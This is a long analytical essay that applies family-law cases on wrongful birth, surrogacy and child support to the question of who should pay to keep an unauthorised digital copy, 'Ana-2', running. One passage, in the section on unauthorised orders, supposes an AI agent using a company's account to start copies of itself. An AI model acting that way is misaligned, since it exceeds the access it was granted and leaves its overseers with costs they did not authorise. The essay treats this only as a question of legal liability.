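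- A court cannot put a price on the benefit of having a healthy child, so it cannot subtract that benefit from the cost of raising one.
- It is morally unacceptable to regard a child as a financial liability.
- The House of Lords had not thought it "fair, just and reasonable" to make the negligent party pay. That test comes from negligence law, but the trial judge thought the result should be the same in contract.
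- If private patients could sue in contract and win, they would be better off than National Health Service patients, who would have to sue in negligence and would lose.
- The agreement did not fix a sum for a breach, so the ordinary law of damages applied, including its policy limits.
- ARB wanted to treat the girl like his other children, and his mixed feelings about her birth did not distinguish him from the mother who lost in *Rees*.

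The clinic had brought R into the case and claimed an indemnity from her for deceit, as the Law Gazette reported in *ARB v IVF Hammersmith Ltd*. If ARB had won and the clinic had recovered the money from R, the girl's mother would have ended up paying her father for the girl's upbringing. Recovering money from a parent in this way can take it out of the child's other home. Recovering it from a developer that copied Ana without permission would not have this drawback, because the developer would not be part of Ana-2's household.

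Texas courts have reached similar results. A woman took Joseph Pressil's sperm to a clinic without his knowledge, claiming to be his wife, and had twins. His claims against the clinic included child support and the cost of raising the boys, according to Midpage's *Joseph Pressil v. Jason A. Gibson*. A trial court dismissed that suit, and he sued his lawyers for mishandling it. In the case against the lawyers, *Pressil v. Gibson* (2015), the Court of Civil Appeals of Texas held that a plaintiff cannot recover damages for mental anguish over the birth of a healthy child.

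*Hardin v. Obstetrical & Gynecological Associates, P.A.* (2017), a Texas appeals court case, concerned sperm stolen from a storage laboratory. A jury had ordered the medical practice to pay $501,900 for mental anguish. Courthouse News reported that, after *Pressil*, the trial judge threw out everything except $1,950 for the removal of two vials from the clinic. If a court treated an unauthorised copy the same way, Ana might recover the value of the scan file but none of the cost of upkeep.

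### Damages in Australia and Singapore

Kerry Melchior was sterilised in Queensland in 1992 but gave birth to a son five years later, because her doctor had wrongly accepted that she had only one fallopian tube. In *Cattanach v Melchior* (2003), the High Court of Australia upheld, by four votes to three, an award of A$105,249.33 for the cost of raising the boy to 18. The majority treated the expense, not the child, as the damage, and refused to subtract the benefits of having a healthy child from the award. Two of them compared these benefits to the free time of an injured miner, whose compensation is not reduced for the time he now has to sit in the sun and read the newspaper.

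Chief Justice Gleeson, who dissented, thought the damage could not be separated from the relationship between parent and child. He also saw no obvious limit to the liability. He asked why a doctor who must pay for schooling and birthday presents should not also pay for university or a wedding.

Three Australian states soon passed laws against such awards for the ordinary costs of a healthy child, as the Singapore Court of Appeal noted when it considered the same question in *Thomson Medical Pte Ltd and others* (2017), better known as *ACB v Thomson Medical*. A clinic had mistakenly fertilised a woman's egg with a stranger's sperm instead of her husband's. She sued for the cost of raising her daughter, including an international school in Beijing and university in Germany.

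The court refused to award upkeep. It reasoned that maintaining a child is part of being a parent, so a mother who has accepted her child cannot call the expense a loss. It also feared that a claim would create a conflict between the mother's interests as a litigant and her duties as a parent, since she would gain by making her daughter sound like a burden. But the judges were uneasy about leaving her with only a small award, and they recognised a different injury, the loss of "genetic affinity" between the child and the rest of the family. They set the damages for it at 30 per cent of the cost of raising her.

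The clinic therefore had to pay a sum based on upkeep, although the court stressed that upkeep was only a benchmark for an injury with no market price. Ana could not claim a loss of genetic affinity, because Ana-2 is far more like her than she wanted. A court would need to identify another injury, such as the loss of control over her own mind. If it then used upkeep as the benchmark, 30 per cent of Ana-2's $2,000 monthly upkeep would be $600 a month.

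### Three rules for an unauthorised copy

A legislature could choose among three simple rules. The copier here is whoever made Ana-2 without permission, presumably the developer.

| Rule | Who bears the cost if the copier is solvent | Who bears it if the copier is bankrupt or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Ana pays | Ana | Ana |
| Ana pays, with recourse against the copier | The copier, after Ana has paid first | Ana |
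| Only the copier pays | The copier | Nobody, without a guarantee or public money |

If Ana alone had to pay, she would be worse off than Seyer, because the Kansas courts made the mother liable for the $7,068 too. The rule would also reward copying people without their consent, since a company that both developed and hosted copies could copy a wealthy woman without asking and bill her $2,000 a month.

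Recourse against the developer would remove that reward if it worked. Ana-2 could collect from Ana at once, without waiting for a court to decide who had wronged whom, and Ana would then sue the developer. In *Mogul Ordered to Divide Estate with Abandoned Copy*, a 2012 short story, a judge makes a man liable for every copy of himself, "voluntary or involuntary", much as a father is liable for a child he did not know he had. The man and his copy then sue the hospital responsible.

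But if Ana's lawsuit took 18 months, she would have to advance $36,000 and would never get it back if the developer failed. Her claim would closely resemble ARB's, since both are claims against a wrongdoer for the cost of supporting someone. An English court might reject hers for the same reasons, leaving her with a duty to pay and no way to recover the money, so a statute would have to say expressly that she can recover upkeep.

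A contract might help Ana against a laboratory she had dealt with herself. The English judges relied on the fact that ARB's contract set no agreed sum, and the Singapore Court of Appeal left open whether it would enforce a clause that set one. Ana could ask the laboratory to promise to pay her the full cost of upkeep for any copy made without her written consent, but that promise would not bind a thief.

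A legislature could also limit how much Ana has to pay up front. If the host paused Ana-2 during the 18-month lawsuit, storage would cost $360 in total, but Ana-2 would lose that time with the people she knows. Ana would still have done nothing to deserve the smaller bill, and the main argument for billing her is that she may be easier to find than the copier.

Charging only the copier is closest to the Illinois rule, which protects a husband who neither consented nor took part. It shares a weakness with the donor exemptions, because Ana-2 may have no other source of support if the copier cannot pay. In Wildhagen, by contrast, the trial court had found that the boy's mother would support him. A financial guarantee helps less here than with a licensed developer, because someone who steals a scan is unlikely to have bought insurance.

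The strict duty in *ARB* suggests a way to fill the gap. A statute could require a laboratory to check Ana's consent with her directly before releasing a scan, and a host to do the same before starting a copy. A laboratory or host that broke this duty, even in good faith, would be jointly and severally liable with the copier for Ana-2's upkeep. It could recover the money from the copier, as the London clinic tried to do from R. Ana-2 would then probably have a solvent debtor, and Ana would not have to pay. Honest laboratories and hosts would sometimes pay for someone else's fraud, but unlike Ana, they could spread the cost over their customers.

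### When a solvent company makes a thousand copies

The court in *Hermesmann* had to choose whether two teenagers or the taxpayers would pay for the child. It ranked her support above the quarrel between her parents, which is a good reason to pay for Ana-2 while Ana and the developer argue about fault. But that ranking does not justify charging Ana instead of a solvent company that did the copying. The public's interest in avoiding the bill also favours charging the company, which can pay far more than a boy who was still at school.

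The difficulty of pricing a child's benefits mostly disappears as well. The host's invoice shows what Ana-2 costs to run, and a court would have little reason to subtract the value of a relationship Ana did not seek. If she profits from Ana-2's work, a court can count that money like any other. But Gleeson's worry about where liability ends becomes more serious. The award in *Cattanach* stopped when the boy turned 18, but Ana-2 was an adult from her first day and may run for centuries, so a statute would have to set an end date or a fixed sum.

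The moral objection to treating a child as a loss depends on who brings the claim. If Ana sued for damages, she would have to argue that Ana-2's existence had cost her money, and Ana-2 could read that argument. If a public official sued the developer directly for Ana-2's support, the official would have to prove only what Ana-2 needs, and nobody would have to describe her as a loss. This is a considerable advantage of charging the copier directly rather than charging Ana and letting her sue to recover the money. It also answers most of the Singapore court's concern about parents who gain by exaggerating.

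That court's other reason was that a mother who has welcomed a child cannot pass the expense to somebody else. This reason does not apply to Ana if she wants nothing to do with Ana-2. But if she befriended Ana-2 out of pity, a court that followed Singapore could hold that she had taken on the upkeep too. A statute should therefore provide that being kind to an unauthorised copy does not make someone liable for its upkeep.

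One of the judges in *McFarlane* thought the full cost of raising a child was out of proportion to the doctor's mistake, and the same concern for fairness to the defendant applies to careless companies. A developer that deliberately makes a thousand copies chooses to take on a bill of $2 million a month, but a laboratory could face the same bill for leaving one file unprotected. A legislature might cap the laboratory's share, perhaps at the $20,000 a month needed to store all the copies, and leave the developer liable for the full amount.

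Either amount would soon bankrupt Ana, because a developer could copy her every few seconds and add to her debt each time. Seyer owed $50 a month for one child, and nobody could give him more children without his involvement. Even if a support formula took only a percentage of Ana's income, each copy would get less as the number of copies grew. Making Ana pay first is meant to give Ana-2 a reliable source of money, so with that many copies the rule would fail them as well as Ana.

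If the original is an AI system, the company that held its weights may be the victim of the theft. It resembles the clinic in *ARB* more than it resembles ARB, because it had custody of the material and controlled access to it. A strict duty would make the company pay for copies that a thief ran on machines outside its control. It could not pause them to save money, and it might not know how many there were. A cap would be especially important here because no insurer could price a promise to support an unknown number of minds.

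## People who commission a child and then back out

Shane Seyer had to support a child conceived when he was too young to consent. John Buzzanca, by contrast, signed a contract to have a child made and then refused to support her. Neither he nor his wife was biologically related to the girl, so the California courts had to decide whether arranging a birth is enough to make someone pay for the child. A developer that orders Ana-2 raises the same question, because it may have no comparable connection to her.

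### Johnson v. Calvert

The courts already had a test of intention, from a dispute over which of two women was a boy's mother. Crispina Calvert had had a hysterectomy but could still produce eggs. In January 1990 she and her husband Mark agreed to pay Anna Johnson, a nurse, $10,000 to carry an embryo made from their egg and sperm. The two sides fell out during the pregnancy, and in July Johnson threatened to keep the child unless the Calverts paid the balance. Both sides went to court.

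In *Johnson v. Calvert* (1993), the California Supreme Court explained that a woman could prove she was a child's mother by having given birth or by a genetic test, but that state law recognised only one natural mother. Johnson had given birth to the boy and Crispina Calvert was his genetic mother, so both women had proof of motherhood under the statute. The court wrote of the Calverts, "But for their acted-on intention, the child would not exist," and held that the natural mother was the woman who had set out to bring about the birth and raise the child.

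The test does not favour genes over pregnancy. In a footnote, the court said that if a woman gives birth using a donated egg and intends to raise the child, she, not the egg donor, is the mother.

The majority gave four arguments for relying on intention. Justice Kennard, who dissented, answered each of them.

| Majority's argument | Kennard's answer |
|---|---|
| Without the intended parents, the child would not exist | Without the surrogate, the child would not exist either |
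| People who first had the idea of the child deserve credit as its conceivers | That is how the law justifies intellectual property, and nobody can own a child |
| The law should respect intentions that people chose deliberately and bargained for | Courts do not enforce every contract, and cannot order a child's delivery like "a truckload of nuts and bolts" |
| A child's interests seldom conflict with those of the adults who chose to create it | They sometimes do, so a judge should consider the child's interests directly |

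Kennard would have sent the case back for a judge to decide which woman should be the boy's legal mother, based on his best interests. The majority objected that this confused parentage with custody.

Her second answer matters most for copies. A developer may own the software that Ana-2 runs on, and a law that made the developer responsible as the originator of an idea would also strengthen its claim to own Ana-2. Basing the duty on what the developer did would be safer. Her first answer weakens a claim for money less than a claim to motherhood, because the court had to choose one mother, while several parties can owe the same debt. A judge could order the developer to pay without first finding that Ana and the host had contributed less.

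### A child with no legal parents

John and Luanne Buzzanca had tried and failed to have a child with five surrogates, according to Capron's *Too Many Parents* (1998). In August 1994 a sixth, Pamela Snell, became pregnant with a frozen embryo left over from another couple's treatment. That couple had ticked a box allowing the clinic to give away their spare embryos. The egg came from a donor, Erin Davidson, who had asked to approve whoever received her eggs. She later said the clinic had used this one without her permission, CBS News reported in *A High-Tech Orphan*.

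John filed for divorce on 30 March 1995, and Snell gave birth to Jaycee four weeks later. The Los Angeles Times' *Case May Redefine Fatherhood in State* listed six potential parents: the Buzzancas, Snell and her husband, and the egg and sperm donors. Capron counted eight, apparently including the donors' spouses.

Luanne took Jaycee home and asked John for support. He argued that no court could make him pay before it had established that he was the father, and the family court judge agreed. The California Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *Jaycee B. v. Superior Court* (1996). It held that a judge can order temporary support if the evidence shows that a man will probably be found to be the father, and John admitted signing the surrogacy contract. The court also did not want to give people in his position a reason to drag out the litigation.

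In 1997, however, the trial judge, Robert Monarch, ended John's $386 monthly payments and ruled that Luanne was not Jaycee's legal mother. She had not supplied the egg, given birth to Jaycee or adopted her. The parties had already agreed that Snell was not the biological mother, so the ruling left Jaycee with no legal parents, as the Los Angeles Times' *Surrogate Ruling Leaves a Girl, 2, Legally Parentless* (1997) reported. Monarch suggested that Luanne adopt her. Jaycee's lawyer pointed out that John would not take part, so an adoption might free him from paying.

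The California Court of Appeal overturned Monarch's ruling in March 1998 (*In re Marriage of Buzzanca*). It declared both Buzzancas Jaycee's parents because she would never have been born if they had not agreed to have the embryo implanted. CBS News later reported that John would pay almost $400 a month for another 13 years.

### From consenting husbands to commissioning couples

*Johnson* alone did not settle the Buzzancas' case. Dolgin points out in *An Emerging Consensus* that the *Johnson* court had used intention to choose between two women who were both biologically connected to the child. It was unclear whether intention could make a parent of someone with no such connection. In 1994 a California court had refused to recognize Cynthia Moschetta as a parent on that basis. Her husband had fathered a child with a surrogate, Elvira Jordan, who supplied the egg as well as carrying the pregnancy,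 so Jordan was the only woman biologically connected to the child.

The judges in *Buzzanca* therefore started from an older rule about husbands. The California Supreme Court's *People v. Sorensen* (1968) concerned a sterile man who had signed a request that a doctor inseminate his wife with donated sperm. He treated the boy as his son for about four years. When the couple separated, his wife said she wanted no support, but in 1966 she fell ill and applied for public assistance. Sorensen refused to pay and was convicted of failing to support his child.

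The Supreme Court upheld the conviction. It reasoned that a sperm donor is no more responsible for the use of his sperm than a blood donor is for the use of his blood. It held the husband responsible because he had agreed to the procedure in the hope of having a child. The court wrote that such a man "cannot create a temporary relation to be assumed and disclaimed at will". A later California statute treats a husband as the natural father if he consents to his wife's insemination with another man's sperm under a doctor's supervision.

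The Court of Appeal extended that statute to the Buzzancas step by step:

1. The statute makes a man without any biological connection the father because he consented to a medical procedure that produced a child. John had consented to one too.
2. It was irrelevant that the doctor had treated Snell instead of Luanne, because the husband's duty comes from his consent.
3. A wife who consents is in the same position as a husband who does, so Luanne was a parent as well. *Johnson* had already applied paternity statutes to mothers.
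4. Luanne and Snell could then both claim to be the mother, and *Johnson*'s test favoured Luanne. Snell had in any case dropped her claim.

The judges said they were not enforcing the surrogacy contract. They treated the couple's agreements as "acts which caused the birth of a child". John had not signed the written contract until after the implantation, but that made no difference, because his lawyer conceded that there had been an oral agreement before it. (In the *Baby S.* case of 2015, a Pennsylvania court held an intended mother responsible by enforcing the contract itself.)

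John's best argument was that Luanne had promised to take full responsibility for the child. The court assumed that she had, but held that it didn't matter because parents in California, as in Kansas, cannot bargain away a child's support. The judges also cited a case in which a man could not recover damages from a woman who had his child after, he said, lying to him about taking the pill. They reasoned that if he was responsible for a birth he had only risked, John was certainly responsible for one he had planned.

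### What a developer would owe

Suppose a developer orders Ana-2 for a research project and loses interest in her a month later. The developer shares none of her memories, and she runs on another company's computers. Under the reasoning in *Buzzanca*, neither fact would excuse the developer from paying for her upkeep, because it ordered a process meant to produce her, just as the Buzzancas agreed to a procedure meant to produce Jaycee.

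Scott Altman, a law professor, told the Los Angeles Times that child support usually falls on someone who caused the child to exist "with full knowledge of the likely consequences". A developer meets that description better than most parents do, because it can check what the host charges before commissioning the copy.

Extending *Buzzanca* to a developer is still a large step. The court was interpreting a statute about married couples, and even so it asked the legislature to address the issue. A developer's duty would need its own legislation.

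Such a law should copy the order for temporary support by making a developer that admits commissioning the copy pay while the court considers its other defences. Jaycee was nearly three years old when the appeal court ruled. Over that time, Ana-2's unpaid bill would have reached about $68,000, and her host would probably have switched her off long before then.

A statute that makes the developer pay for Ana-2's upkeep should not also give it a parent's rights or authority over her. The court that made John pay for Jaycee also gave him a right to seek visits with her, and legal parents normally make decisions for their children. Ana-2 is an adult who can decide for herself whether to see the developer or be paused.

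### Orders through a platform

A company might let customers order copies on its website. If a customer orders Ana-2, the customer seems to be the intended parent. The company might then compare itself to the agency that was paid to introduce the Buzzancas to Snell and that nobody asked to support Jaycee.

But that agency supplied neither the embryo nor the womb. When a platform copies its own AI model and runs the copy on its own machines, it supplies everything, and the customer only places the order. Its position resembles that of Elvira Jordan in *Moschetta*, who remained the legal mother although another couple had commissioned the child. Jordan wanted the child and a platform may not, so the comparison shows only that a supplier can remain legally responsible when someone else places the order. The judges in *Buzzanca* noted that nobody in *Moschetta* had considered whether the intended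 mother might be responsible too. The law could therefore make both the customer and the platform liable for a copy's upkeep.

How much the customer knew should affect who pays. Sorensen had to pay partly because a reasonable man in his position would know he was taking on a father's responsibilities. A customer who clicks "add assistant" may not know that the button creates a mind with interests of its own. If the platform did not explain this, it should bear the whole cost, since only it knew what the order would produce. If it did explain, the customer should pay first and the platform should cover any shortfall. The platform would then have reason to check its customers' finances, or to refuse an order for a thousand copies from someone who can afford only one.

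### Orders nobody authorised

If an employee ordered Ana-2 through the company's account without permission, the company would argue that, like Eric Wildhagen in Illinois, it had never consented. But other husbands have lost that argument because of how they behaved. The California Court of Appeal cites a Texas husband who had not consented in writing but knew about the insemination, went to childbirth classes and called the child "our baby". The Texas court held that he had ratified the procedure. In New Jersey, a husband who had agreed at first remained liable because he could not prove clearly that he had changed his mind.

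A company acts only through its staff, so it could deny placing almost any order if Ana-2 had to prove that the directors approved it. The law could presume that an order from the company's account is the company's own and let the company prove otherwise. If the company learned about Ana-2 and kept using her work, it would have ratified the order. Keeping her running while it investigated should not count as ratification, because otherwise its lawyers would advise it to delete her at once.

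If the company proved that the employee had acted alone, the employee would be responsible, but few employees could pay $2,000 a month for long. A legislature could still make the company pay, since it had given the employee access to the account, and let it seek repayment from the employee. The same presumption would be useful if an AI agent with access to the company's account started copies of itself, because the agent may have no assets and, in a state like Utah, could not legally owe anything.

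### When the developer sells the copy

A developer that no longer wants Ana-2 might sell her to another firm along with its computers and contracts. If the sale ended the developer's duty to pay for her upkeep, any developer could escape that duty by selling its copies for a dollar to a company that couldn't afford to maintain them.

Family law lets parents transfer their duty to support a child through adoption, but not through a private agreement. The *Buzzanca* opinion cites a California case, *In re Marriage of Ayo* (1987), as an example. A man had adopted his wife's son and then divorced her. When the boy's biological father began visiting him again, the former wife agreed to release the adoptive father from any claims concerning the boy, and a judge signed the agreement. More than five years later she asked for support, and the appeal court held the release invalid. Adoption had made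 the man responsible for the boy, and he remained responsible even though the biological father had returned.

By analogy, a firm that buys Ana-2 should become liable for her upkeep when it takes control of her, and the developer should remain liable too. A court or regulator could release the developer after checking that the buyer can pay. If the developer could never be released, it would have to insure against the failure of every later owner. It might then keep a copy it had no use for, even if another firm would treat her better.

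Calling the transfer a "sale" is a problem if Ana-2 has interests that matter morally. In *Johnson*, the surrogate argued that her contract broke a California law against paying a parent to consent to an adoption. The court disagreed because the Calverts had paid her for pregnancy and labour, not for giving up a child. A buyer could similarly pay for the developer's equipment and take over its hosting contract, but paying for Ana-2 herself would be harder to defend. Unlike a baby, Ana-2 can also say whether she wants to go. But her agreement should not release the developer, because she may know very little about the buyer's finances.

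### When Ana orders the copy herself

Ana might commission Ana-2 to share her work, or so that a version of herself survives her death. She would be both the original and the person who commissioned the copy, and *Sorensen* would be a strong precedent against her if she changed her mind. The company that made the copy would be in roughly the position of the Buzzancas' clinic.

Ana has one argument that no parent has, because Ana-2 remembers making the same decision. The judges in *Buzzanca* relied on estoppel, which stops people from agreeing to something and then denying the consequences. Ana could say that estoppel applies to Ana-2 as well. The argument might justify sharing the cost if a court had also divided their savings. But if Ana kept the house and the bank account, she would be asking Ana-2, who woke up with nothing, to pay for a decision whose benefits only Ana kept.

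Developers may try to make other originals look like Ana in this example. John's signature on the surrogacy contract bound him even though he told the court he had signed only to appease Luanne. A developer could put Ana's name beside its own on its order form, and she might sign without much thought because the laboratory had asked her to. A law for copies should treat an original's signature only as consent to copying, unless she placed the order on a separate form that stated the monthly cost.

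### Developers that only want labour

A developer could object that it is nothing like an intended parent. *Johnson*'s test requires a woman to intend both the birth and the raising of the child, whereas the developer may want a copy only to answer customers' emails.

John said he did not want to raise Jaycee either. In a footnote, the Court of Appeal said he would not be the first man to owe a duty because he helped cause a child's birth, "regardless of whether he really wanted to assume it". But he had signed a contract saying that he and Luanne would raise her, and the court described a consenting husband as someone who intends to raise the child. A developer's lawyer could fairly argue that *Buzzanca* requires a stated intention to raise the child, even an insincere one. A statute for copies would have to drop this requirement expressly.

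There are good reasons not to make the duty to pay depend on motive. The majority in *Johnson* thought that adults who choose to have a child will usually look after its interests. That supports letting them raise the child, but it doesn't justify excusing people with worse motives from paying. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines a company called OpenMind that creates a mind called Emma because she will be useful, with no plan to love her or promote her happiness for her own sake. The paper counts this as one reason to think that OpenMind wronged her, so it would be strange to treat the same motive as a reason to excuse the company from paying for her upkeep.

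*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) quotes Schwitzgebel and Garza's view that AI creators would probably have obligations "similar to those of parent to child". The paper bases the comparison on three facts: creators bring a mind into existence without its consent, shape how it thinks and control the conditions it lives in. None of these requires a wish to raise anyone. A developer that orders Ana-2 only for labour does the first and may do the other two, although Ana-2 may remember consenting.

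### Developers that state no intention

If intention creates the duty, a developer can also try to avoid the duty by denying the intention in writing. It might describe Ana-2 as a test file on its order form and add that nobody intends to create a person. John similarly pointed out that he had signed no contract before the implantation. The court looked at what he had agreed to and what followed from it. A court could likewise look at the developer's payments and its instructions to the host.

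If causation alone created liability, however, too many people would be liable. Kennard's point about the surrogate applies equally to the clinic and to the technician who thawed the embryo. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes genetic, gestational, intentional and causal accounts of parenthood. *A lost cause?* argues that any account based on causal responsibility for a child's existence faces fundamental problems. Cholbi, in *How Procreation Generates Parental Rights and Obligations*, offers a narrower basis by treating procreation as a type of action, "not merely a causal relation".

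Requiring that a party acted helps to exclude Ana if she only lay in a scanner for a medical study, but it would include the technician who starts Ana-2. A statute could instead make a party liable if it orders a copy for its own purposes and knows, or should know, that the copy will run as a mind. This would exclude the technician, who works for someone else's purposes, but include a developer that calls Ana-2 a test file and then gives her a job.

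## Gestational surrogates and companies that host copies

In family law, the closest counterpart to a company that hosts a digital copy is the gestational surrogate. American and English law differ on what she owes once the child is born, and in one American case a state sought child support from a surrogate before any court had decided who the mother was.

### In re Baby S.

Sherri Shepherd, a television presenter, and her husband Lamar Sally hired a surrogacy company in November 2012. Judge Gantman (2015) recounts in *In re Baby S.* that Shepherd wanted a surrogate in a state where she could be named on the birth certificate without adopting the child. The company found J.B., a Pennsylvania woman who had already carried a child for another couple. Under their contract of 12 September 2013, Shepherd and Sally would accept legal parentage and J.B. would have no parental rights or obligations.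 The couple could cancel under certain conditions, but not once J.B. was pregnant. Shepherd paid more than $100,000 towards the costs, and Sally paid $5,000.

J.B. became pregnant that November with an embryo made from Sally's sperm and an anonymous donor's egg. In April 2014, with her marriage failing, Shepherd refused to sign the papers for a court order naming her and Sally as the parents. J.B. asked a court for that order on 17 July but gave birth on 5 August, before any judge had ruled. The birth certificate named J.B. as the mother and left the father's name blank.

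Sally took the baby to California. Shepherd had not added the boy to her insurance, so Sally applied for public medical cover. On paper, J.B. was the boy's absent parent. According to the Bar Association of San Francisco, when a parent is absent from the home, California officials must refer such an application to the local child-support agency, which must then try to obtain support.

Accounts differ on how far California went in seeking payment from J.B. The Bar Association's article says the state was forcing her to pay, and BuzzFeed News' *Sherri Shepherd Must Support Estranged Son Who Was Born Using A Surrogate* says the state began a case against her. Gantman's opinion records only J.B.'s statement that the state had contacted her about her potential liability. None of the three mentions a sum she paid.

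On 21 April 2015 the trial court declared Shepherd and Sally the legal parents and made Shepherd liable for J.B.'s legal expenses. Shepherd appealed, arguing that Pennsylvania recognised parentage only through biology or adoption and that the contract violated public policy. The Superior Court of Pennsylvania ruled against her on 23 November, for these reasons:

- A court can void a contract on grounds of public policy only if opinion against it is virtually unanimous, and the legislature's silence on surrogacy showed nothing of the kind.
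- The state health department had a 20-year-old procedure for putting intended parents on birth certificates, and the couple's first lawyer had used it hundreds of times.
- In *Ferguson v. McKiernan* (2007), Pennsylvania's highest court had enforced an oral agreement that released a sperm donor from child support. (Kansas refused to enforce William Marotta's written one.)
- J.B. was not the biological mother, so she had no parental rights to give up and Shepherd did not need to adopt.
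- The boy would not have been born without Shepherd's actions and her express agreement to be his mother.

The trial judge had conceded that no court could force Shepherd to act as a mother, but held that it could impose "at least, the financial responsibilities". Pennsylvania's Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2016. By then Shepherd was paying $4,100 a month, according to the Associated Press' *Actress Sherri Shepherd loses surrogacy case, paying support*.

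The same court has since endorsed this approach. In *Glover v. Junior*, Justice Dougherty (2025) listed contract among four existing routes to parentage in Pennsylvania for children born through assisted reproduction, and added the parties' intention as a fifth.

Justia Verdict points out that neither woman wanted to be the boy's mother, and cites a 2014 newspaper report that intended parents back out of surrogacy more often than surrogates do. A company that hosts copies is likewise more likely to be left with a copy that nobody will pay for than to fight a developer for possession of one.

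J.B. had a sound contract and won, but for eight and a half months she was the only parent on record. A public agency that paid for Ana-2's upkeep would also look for someone to bill, and might find only the host on record. Ana-2's upkeep over the same period would come to $17,000.

### What a surrogate owes under the Uniform Parentage Act

J.B. had to rely on general contract law because Pennsylvania had no surrogacy statute. The model law in *UPA 2017 Final Act* (2017) would have settled her position at birth. Under section 809, the intended parents automatically become the parents, and a gestational surrogate is not a parent. The surrogacy agreement must also make the intended parents responsible for supporting all resulting children from birth, regardless of their number or condition.

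The act's main rules for surrogates appear below, with a possible counterpart for hosts. The counterparts are inferences.

| Subject | Rule for a gestational surrogate | Counterpart for a host |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility (section 802) | She is at least 21, has given birth before, and has had a medical evaluation and a mental-health consultation | It has shown that it can pause, restart and move a copy without damage |
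| Legal advice (802 and 803) | She has her own lawyer throughout, and the intended parents pay | Ana-2 has her own lawyer, and the developer pays |
| Health decisions (804) | She makes all decisions about her health and her pregnancy | None |
| Handover (811 and 812) | A court can order her to surrender the child | A court can order it to transfer the copy |
| Parentage (809) | She is not a parent | It has no general duty of upkeep |

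The table assigns the lawyer to Ana-2 instead of the hosting company because the company can afford its own, while Ana-2 does not yet exist when the developer and the host sign their contract. In *Baby S.*, a guardian ad litem, a person who represents a child's interests in a lawsuit, filed arguments on the baby's behalf. Someone could do the same for Ana-2. The act also gives the child, but no other outsider, rights under the surrogacy agreement. A similar clause in a hosting contract would let Ana-2's representative enforce the developer's promise to pay.

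A surrogate's right to make her own health decisions has no counterpart for a host, because that right protects her body. Under section 812, no court can order her to become pregnant, to end or continue a pregnancy, or to undergo a medical procedure. According to the official comment, such an order might violate her constitutional rights. A host has no body, so a legislature can demand much more of it. The legislature could forbid the host to alter, delete or duplicate Ana-2, and require it to keep her data intact and backed up. Surrogacy law offers no model for these duties. The London clinic in *ARB* is a better model, because it had custody of embryos and owed a strict duty not to thaw them without consent.

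The duty to hand over comes from surrogacy law and matters most when a bill is unpaid. Under the 2017 act, Anna Johnson could have sued the Calverts for the balance of her fee, but the Calverts would have been the parents from birth and could have got a court order for the child she threatened to keep. By analogy, an unpaid host could sue the developer. Unlike a garage, which might keep a car until its owner pays for the repairs, the host could not hold Ana-2's data as security.

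Section 809 no longer exempts a surrogate if the child turns out to be her own genetic child, and a court then applies the ordinary rules of parentage. An AI company that runs a copy of its own model is in a similar position and should not be able to claim a host's exemption.

### The surrogate as legal mother in England

English law starts from the opposite rule. Under the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008*, the woman who carries a child, "and no other woman", is the mother, even if the egg came from someone else. She is the mother "for all purposes", which would include financial support. If she is married, her spouse is usually the second parent. Her agreement with the intended parents does not protect her, because surrogacy arrangements are unenforceable in Britain (Surrogacy UK, *SUK parliamentary briefing note July 2026*, 2026).

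She remains the mother until a court makes a parental order, which transfers parenthood to the intended parents, or someone adopts the child. The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* sets these conditions for an order:

- The intended parents normally apply within six months of the birth, and the child lives with them.
- At least one of them supplied the egg or sperm.
- The surrogate agrees freely and unconditionally, and her agreement does not count if she gives it less than six weeks after the birth.
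- Nobody has paid for the arrangement beyond reasonable expenses, unless the court authorises it.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics reports that the process typically takes six to nine months. It also reports that some surrogates dislike being responsible for a child in the meantime, because the intended parents might withdraw and leave the surrogate to raise the child or place it for adoption.

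J.B. would have been in a worse position in England. The act lets intended parents apply for an order, but a surrogate cannot seek one against them, so J.B. could not have used it to make Shepherd the mother. Sally could now apply alone if he met the residence rules, because the embryo came from his sperm. An order granted to him would release J.B. without making Shepherd a parent. If Sally had backed out as well, J.B. would have remained the mother until somebody adopted the boy.

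The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in England and Wales and in Scotland, proposed a different system in 2023. According to the Law Commission's *Surrogacy laws to be overhauled under new reforms*, screening would take place beforehand and the intended parents would become parents at birth, unless the surrogate withdrew her consent. In April 2025 a health minister wrote that the government could not prioritise the reform, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *UK government postpones surrogacy law reform*.

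More than 110,000 people then signed Frisby's (2026) petition, *Change surrogacy law to recognise intended parents from birth*. The government replied that it had no current plans to review the law. MPs debated the petition on 7 September 2026 (Sugg, 2026, *Gay dads speak out after minister rules against immediate surrogacy law reform*). The minister, Diana Johnson, acknowledged the calls for change but said there was too little parliamentary time (Today's Family Lawyer, *Government rules out bringing forward surrogacy reforms after petition triggers debate*). Opponents argued that the court process protects surrogates and children. The 2008 rules remain in force.

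### Which rule suits a host

Under the English model, the host would have to pay for Ana-2's upkeep from the moment it started her until a public register named somebody else. Someone would therefore always be responsible for her upkeep, even if the developer refused to sign a form. The host would also have a strong reason to check the developer's finances before starting her.

But the host might wait a long time to be released from this duty. Six to nine months of upkeep would cost $12,000 to $18,000, and if nobody ever registered, the host would owe upkeep indefinitely. Deleting Ana-2 would stop the bills, so the rule would be dangerous without a ban on deletion. The rule would also discourage hosts from rescuing a copy whose previous host was closing down.

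Several of the English conditions would make no sense for copies. If registration required something like a genetic link with Ana-2, a developer could never register, and a ban on payment would rule out commercial hosting. The six-week wait protects a woman who has just given birth. A host needs no such protection, but Ana-2 might need a few weeks to decide whether to object to whoever wants to register.

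The American model frees the host from paying upkeep, but it works only if a solvent developer is already bound to pay. A statute could combine the two models, much as the Law Commissions proposed for surrogacy. The host would owe no upkeep if the developer registered before the host started Ana-2, but a host that started an unregistered copy would pay for its upkeep until someone registered. A host that took in a copy during an emergency could be required only to store it.

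Many cloud companies do not know what their customers' programs do. Charging a host $2,000 a month would be harsh if it had no reason to suspect it was running a mind. Such a host could still follow a simpler rule for all customers, such as keeping their data for a fixed period after a missed payment.

### A pregnancy ends by itself

J.B. knew when she signed that her part would last about nine months. Shepherd's refusal to cooperate did not prevent the birth, and Sally could then look after the boy without J.B.'s help. A surrogate's exemption from support therefore begins at birth, when the child no longer needs her body.

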